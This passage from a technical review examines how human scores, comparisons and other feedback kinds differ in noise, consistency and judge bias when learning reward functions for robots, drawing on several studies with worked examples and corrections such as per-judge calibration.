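Both errors shrink in proportion to d/n, so which format is better depends on the noise, not on the number of answers. But the constants are too loose to show which is better in most cases. Even at κ = 1/4, σc must be about nine times σo before the theorem guarantees that comparisons give the smaller error, and below 1.4% of σo before it guarantees that scores do.

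For items of nearly equal quality, a standard large-sample calculation gives a more precise estimate of the error for comparisons, about 0.79dσo²/n. Comparisons are therefore more accurate than scores if σo is less than about 1.13σc. If someone compared items by subtracting two private scores, σo would be √2 · σc, or about 1.41σc, and the error would be 57% larger than with scores. For the same number of answers, comparisons are therefore more accurate only if people have a better way to compare items than scoring both.

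They often do. Shah and colleagues gave seven tasks to 100 people each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person was randomly assigned either to answer with numbers or to pick the larger of two. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted ties as half an error:

| Task | Wrong, direct comparison | Wrong, converted scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
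| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

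The times are for the whole task. The comparison version probably required about half as many answers, because it grouped the questions into pairs. If so, giving one score took clearly longer than making one comparison only for spelling mistakes and distances.

Scores did worst on distances, where people may know which of two cities is further away without knowing either distance in miles. Scoring a robot's behaviour is more like judging the taglines and search results, because there is no correct answer to estimate. The gap on those two tasks was only two and five percentage points, and the figures there show how often people disagreed with one another.

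In all seven tasks, pairs derived from scores were wrong more often than direct comparisons. Liu and colleagues' method trains on derived pairs, so this higher error rate matters, although the method gets many more pairs from each answer.

Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values from the answers of five people at a time, rescaling the estimates to run from −1 to 1. For distances, the average squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with scores. For spelling mistakes, it was 0.36 with comparisons and 0.35 with scores. Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few answers of both kinds on items with known values and measuring the noise before choosing a format. A robot designer rarely knows the true values, but could ask people to judge some attempts twice, which would show whether their judgements are inconsistent but not whether they are biased.

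According to *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), comparisons, ratings and mixtures of the two recover the underlying scores about equally well for the same budget. Comparisons are slightly ahead, though a mixture does best in some settings. People can also say how strongly they prefer one trajectory to another. In a user study in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), these graded comparisons led to significantly better learning than plain choices, although users found plain choices slightly easier.

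### Scoring the same clips twice

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, measured how consistently people rate the same behaviour when they see it twice. They recruited 90 people through Mechanical Turk to watch 200 three-second clips, each showing one move by a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the participants labelled each move good or bad, and the others scored it from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips repeated the first hundred. The researchers didn't tell participants about the repetition, and three robotics experts in a pilot test didn't notice it.

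| Feedback | Same answer both times |
| --- | --- |
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| Score from 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% |
| Score, within 1 point | 58.2% |
| Score, within 2 points | 77.7% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as good-or-bad labels if small mismatches are ignored. But a tolerance of two points is generous. Scores picked at random between 0 and 10 would match within two points 40% of the time, and scores picked at random between 6 and 10 would do so 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random good-or-bad labels. The last row may therefore make people who use only part of the scale look more consistent than they are.

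Errors of a point or two do little harm in a least-squares fit if they average to zero over the session, but many people's averages shifted. In the second half, 74 of the 90 participants changed their average by more than half a point on the 0–10 scale, or by more than 5 "good" labels per hundred clips. Random inconsistency explains some of these shifts, since a person who changes 24 labels in a hundred at random will exceed the five-label threshold about 30% of the time. A statistical test gives a more cautious count, with 15 of the 45 people who gave labels and 27 of the 45 who gave scores answering significantly differently in the second half.

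For a given judge, such a shift acts like a constant bias that takes a new value partway through the session. Among those who gave scores, 25 became more generous and 16 became stricter, so a single correction for everyone would make some people's scores worse. The study took about half an hour in both groups, which suggests that scoring took no more effort than labelling. Because the shifts happened within that half hour, standards can drift well before a judge has given the few hundred scores that Liu and colleagues' method needs.

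### Rescaling each judge's scores

Yu and colleagues designed an algorithm called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) to make scores usable by methods that expect positive and negative feedback. It sorts each judge's scores into a good group and a bad group without a fixed cut-off:

1. It splits the first 20 scores at their average.
2. It tries each new score in both groups and keeps it in the one that puts the groups further apart, as measured by the Wasserstein distance.
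3. If the new score lies within three standard deviations of the centre of both groups, it usually moves the lowest good score to the bad group and the highest bad score to the good group.
4. It gives the new score a weight that depends on where the score lies in its group.

Suppose the good scores form a bell curve around 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the bad scores centre on 3. An 8.5 gets a weight of about 1.84 and a 6 gets 0.75. As printed, the formula gives a 5 a weight of 0.91, more than the 6, even though a 5 is closer to the bad group than a 6 is. This seems to conflict with the stated aim of giving doubtful scores less weight.

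Adding a point to all of a judge's scores, or doubling them, changes neither the groups nor the weights. STEADY therefore removes both a constant bias and a stretched scale. It probably adapts slowly to drift, because old scores stay in the groups.

To test it, Yu and colleagues trained a TAMER agent on each person's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. The table shows how much higher the average return was with STEADY than with each alternative:

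| Alternative | Advantage of STEADY |
| --- | --- |
| Good-or-bad labels from people | 4.2 |
| Raw scores minus 5 | 5.1 |
| Scores above 5 count as good, the rest as bad | 5.0 |
| Scores above the average of the last 20 count as good, the rest as bad | 6.1 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Without STEADY, the scores did about a point worse than simple labels, so a finer scale helped only after the algorithm adjusted for each judge. The moving average did worst, possibly because 20 clips cover little more than one attempt, so about half the moves in a good attempt would count as bad. Yu and colleagues developed and tested STEADY on the same task with scores for single moves, and nobody seems to have tested it on scores for whole trajectories.

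### Ratings against five other kinds of feedback

Human studies usually compare at most two kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six, using a scripted judge in ten simulated tasks, including walking, driving and sweeping an object into a hole. The judge could rate a 50-step segment from 1 to 10, compare two segments, demonstrate the task, correct a segment by showing a better one, give a reward to a group of similar states and actions (a "description"), or compare two such groups.

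For ratings, Metz and colleagues trained a neural network to predict rewards that add up to the rating, which is the least-squares approach without hand-picked features. Each kind of feedback had a data set of 10,000 answers. Without noise, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons between segments in many tasks, and the two kinds of description generally did best. This is partly because a description gives the reward for a single moment, which the learner would otherwise have to work out from a total. They acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

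Metz and colleagues then added noise to the judge's answers. This weakened the correlation with the true reward more for rewards learned from ratings and comparisons than for those learned from descriptions. But the agents often still performed surprisingly well, and moderate noise sometimes improved their performance. The researchers suggest that noise acts like label smoothing.

The noise pulled high and low ratings toward the middle of the scale, as well as adding random error. The program kept every rating between 1 and 10, so noise could only lower a true 10 or raise a true 1. With the noise parameter at 0.5, a true 10 would average about 6.6 and a true 1 about 4.4. Real judges may show a similar effect near the ends of a scale. In comparisons, the noise mostly reversed close pairs, and Metz and colleagues warn that this may underestimate slips such as clicking the wrong button.

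When Metz and colleagues reduced the number of answers, ratings got noticeably worse, while comparisons were affected relatively little. This is evidence against the claim, made by El Asri and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, that scores need fewer answers than comparisons, although each comparison covers two segments. Metz and colleagues caution that drawing the smaller samples from the full data sets may have affected the results, particularly for ratings and descriptions.

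Averaging the predictions of all six reward functions matched the best single kind of feedback on HalfCheetah, but did no better than the average single kind on a two-legged walking task. Correlation with the true reward was again a poor predictor of how well the trained agent performed. Agents on a humanoid task reached nearly expert performance with rewards that correlated poorly with the true ones, while agents on Ant were mediocre despite high correlation.

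### Judges who use the scale differently

When several people score the same behaviour, scores can vary more between judges than between attempts. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people rated how human-like a robot's handwriting looked for the same 52 letters. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 100, the most generous person averaged 96 and the strictest 50, while the averages for individual letters ranged only from 57 to 84. Yu and colleagues also found that 84% of pairs of people who scored the same clips differed significantly in how they used the scale, compared with 58% for good-or-bad labels.

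Suppose three judges score the same three attempts, and the second judge is strict while the third uses only a narrow part of the scale:

| Judge | Scores | Minus the judge's average | Also divided by the judge's standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 2, 5, 8 | −3, 0, 3 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Strict | 1, 4, 7 | −3, 0, 3 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Narrow | 6, 7, 8 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |

Subtracting each judge's average score removes a constant bias, and dividing by the standard deviation of that judge's scores removes differences in scale. This calibration works only if the judges saw attempts of similar quality. If a strict judge joined after the robot had improved, subtracting that judge's average would remove the improvement along with the strictness.

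*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a preliminary working paper, describes a similar case outside robotics. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent. A second regular reviewer joined in May, scored about half of each later batch, and was stricter than the first by 0.79 standard deviations. That alone would lower a batch's average by about 0.4 standard deviations. The raw scores therefore levelled off, although the adjusted scores showed that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August.

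The adjustment was possible because both reviewers had scored recordings from the same batches. Within a batch, both reviewers score the same agent, so a consistent gap between their scores reflects a difference in strictness. This holds only if neither reviewer systematically gets harder recordings and each reviewer's strictness stays constant. Zhang and Esposito also treat strictness as specific to each kind of fault, because a reviewer may be harsh about delays but lenient about interruptions. Correcting only the overall score would leave those biases in place, and a reward function trained on the scores could learn them as preferences.

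Overlap can't reveal a drift that all reviewers share. If both reviewers became stricter in the same week, their scores would fall just as they would if the agent had got worse. Having them rescore some old recordings would help to tell the two apart.

Another remedy is to leave out unreliable judges. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025), 49 people gave 6,481 scores to trajectories of robots moving among people, with five questions repeated to check consistency. The researchers screened the judges for agreement with themselves and with others, keeping 22 people and 4,402 scores. They recognise that with only five repeated questions, one or two changed answers can make a careful judge look unreliable. Screening out people who disagree with the rest can also remove genuine minority preferences, such as wanting a robot to keep a greater distance.

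### Scores that depend on what came before

A judge who sees attempts one at a time must score the early ones without knowing how good the later ones will be. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) argue that this makes judges cautious at first. They cite figure skating, where performing one place later raises a skater's percentile by 2% on average.

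Caution can even be the best strategy. Suppose a judge wants each score to show where an attempt ranks in the whole collection, and the attempts arrive in random order. If the current attempt ranks r-th from the bottom among the t seen so far, its expected position on a scale from 0 to 10 is

10 · r / (t + 1)

An excellent attempt that beats everything before it would get a 5 if it came first, 6.7 if it came second and 9 if it came ninth. The scale widens as the session goes on, even though the judge isn't careless or biased in the usual sense. Subtracting a constant can't correct this, and using only the order of the scores doesn't fully correct it, because a first attempt that is the best of nine still gets a 5, below the 6 that the judge gives a mediocre ninth attempt.

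Wang and Pananjady's algorithm takes the position into account. In this example, a 6 for the ninth attempt means it ranks about sixth from the bottom of the nine, so the algorithm inserts it there, whatever score the first attempt received. In simulations and on scores they collected from online workers, this often recovered the true ranking better than sorting by score. The method assumes that judges start with little knowledge of the range of quality, so scores from experienced judges should need less correction.

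The previous attempt can also influence the next score, but the evidence on the direction of the effect is mixed. In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment, people who had seen the virtual dog behave badly rated the same route higher than the others did, which is a contrast effect. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports a similar pattern for appearance. The cute robot's average cuteness rating was 4.29 when people saw it second and 3.71 when they saw it first. The ordinary robot's was 2.43 when they saw it second and 3.14 when they saw it first. But whichever robot came first got a higher overall rating, 3.86 against 3.35. The robot ratings varied so much between people that chance could explain any of these differences.

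*Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012) found that people rating things online tended to give a high rating after a high one and a low rating after a low one. If a robot's judge did this, one lucky attempt would raise the scores of the next few, whereas a contrast effect would lower them.

When attempts come from a log, showing them in random order makes most of these effects closer to zero-mean noise, because good and bad attempts are then equally likely to appear early, late or after an excellent one. This is harder when the agent learns during the session, because its later attempts are usually better and the judge's standards may rise at the same time, but a program can still mix some old attempts in with the new ones. Methods that use only the order of scores can also pair only attempts that the same judge scored at about the same time, though this discards most of the pairs.

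Reference examples address the problem while the judge is scoring. Wang and Pananjady mention large essay-marking programmes, which occasionally insert essays with known marks and tell graders when they deviate. Wang and Pananjady are more doubtful about letting judges revise earlier scores, because this takes effort and a good memory, and in a competition it invites tactical scoring. These objections apply less to the interface that Liu and colleagues built, because a robot's judge has no competitor to favour and can replay the recordings. The interface's effect on consistency has not been tested.
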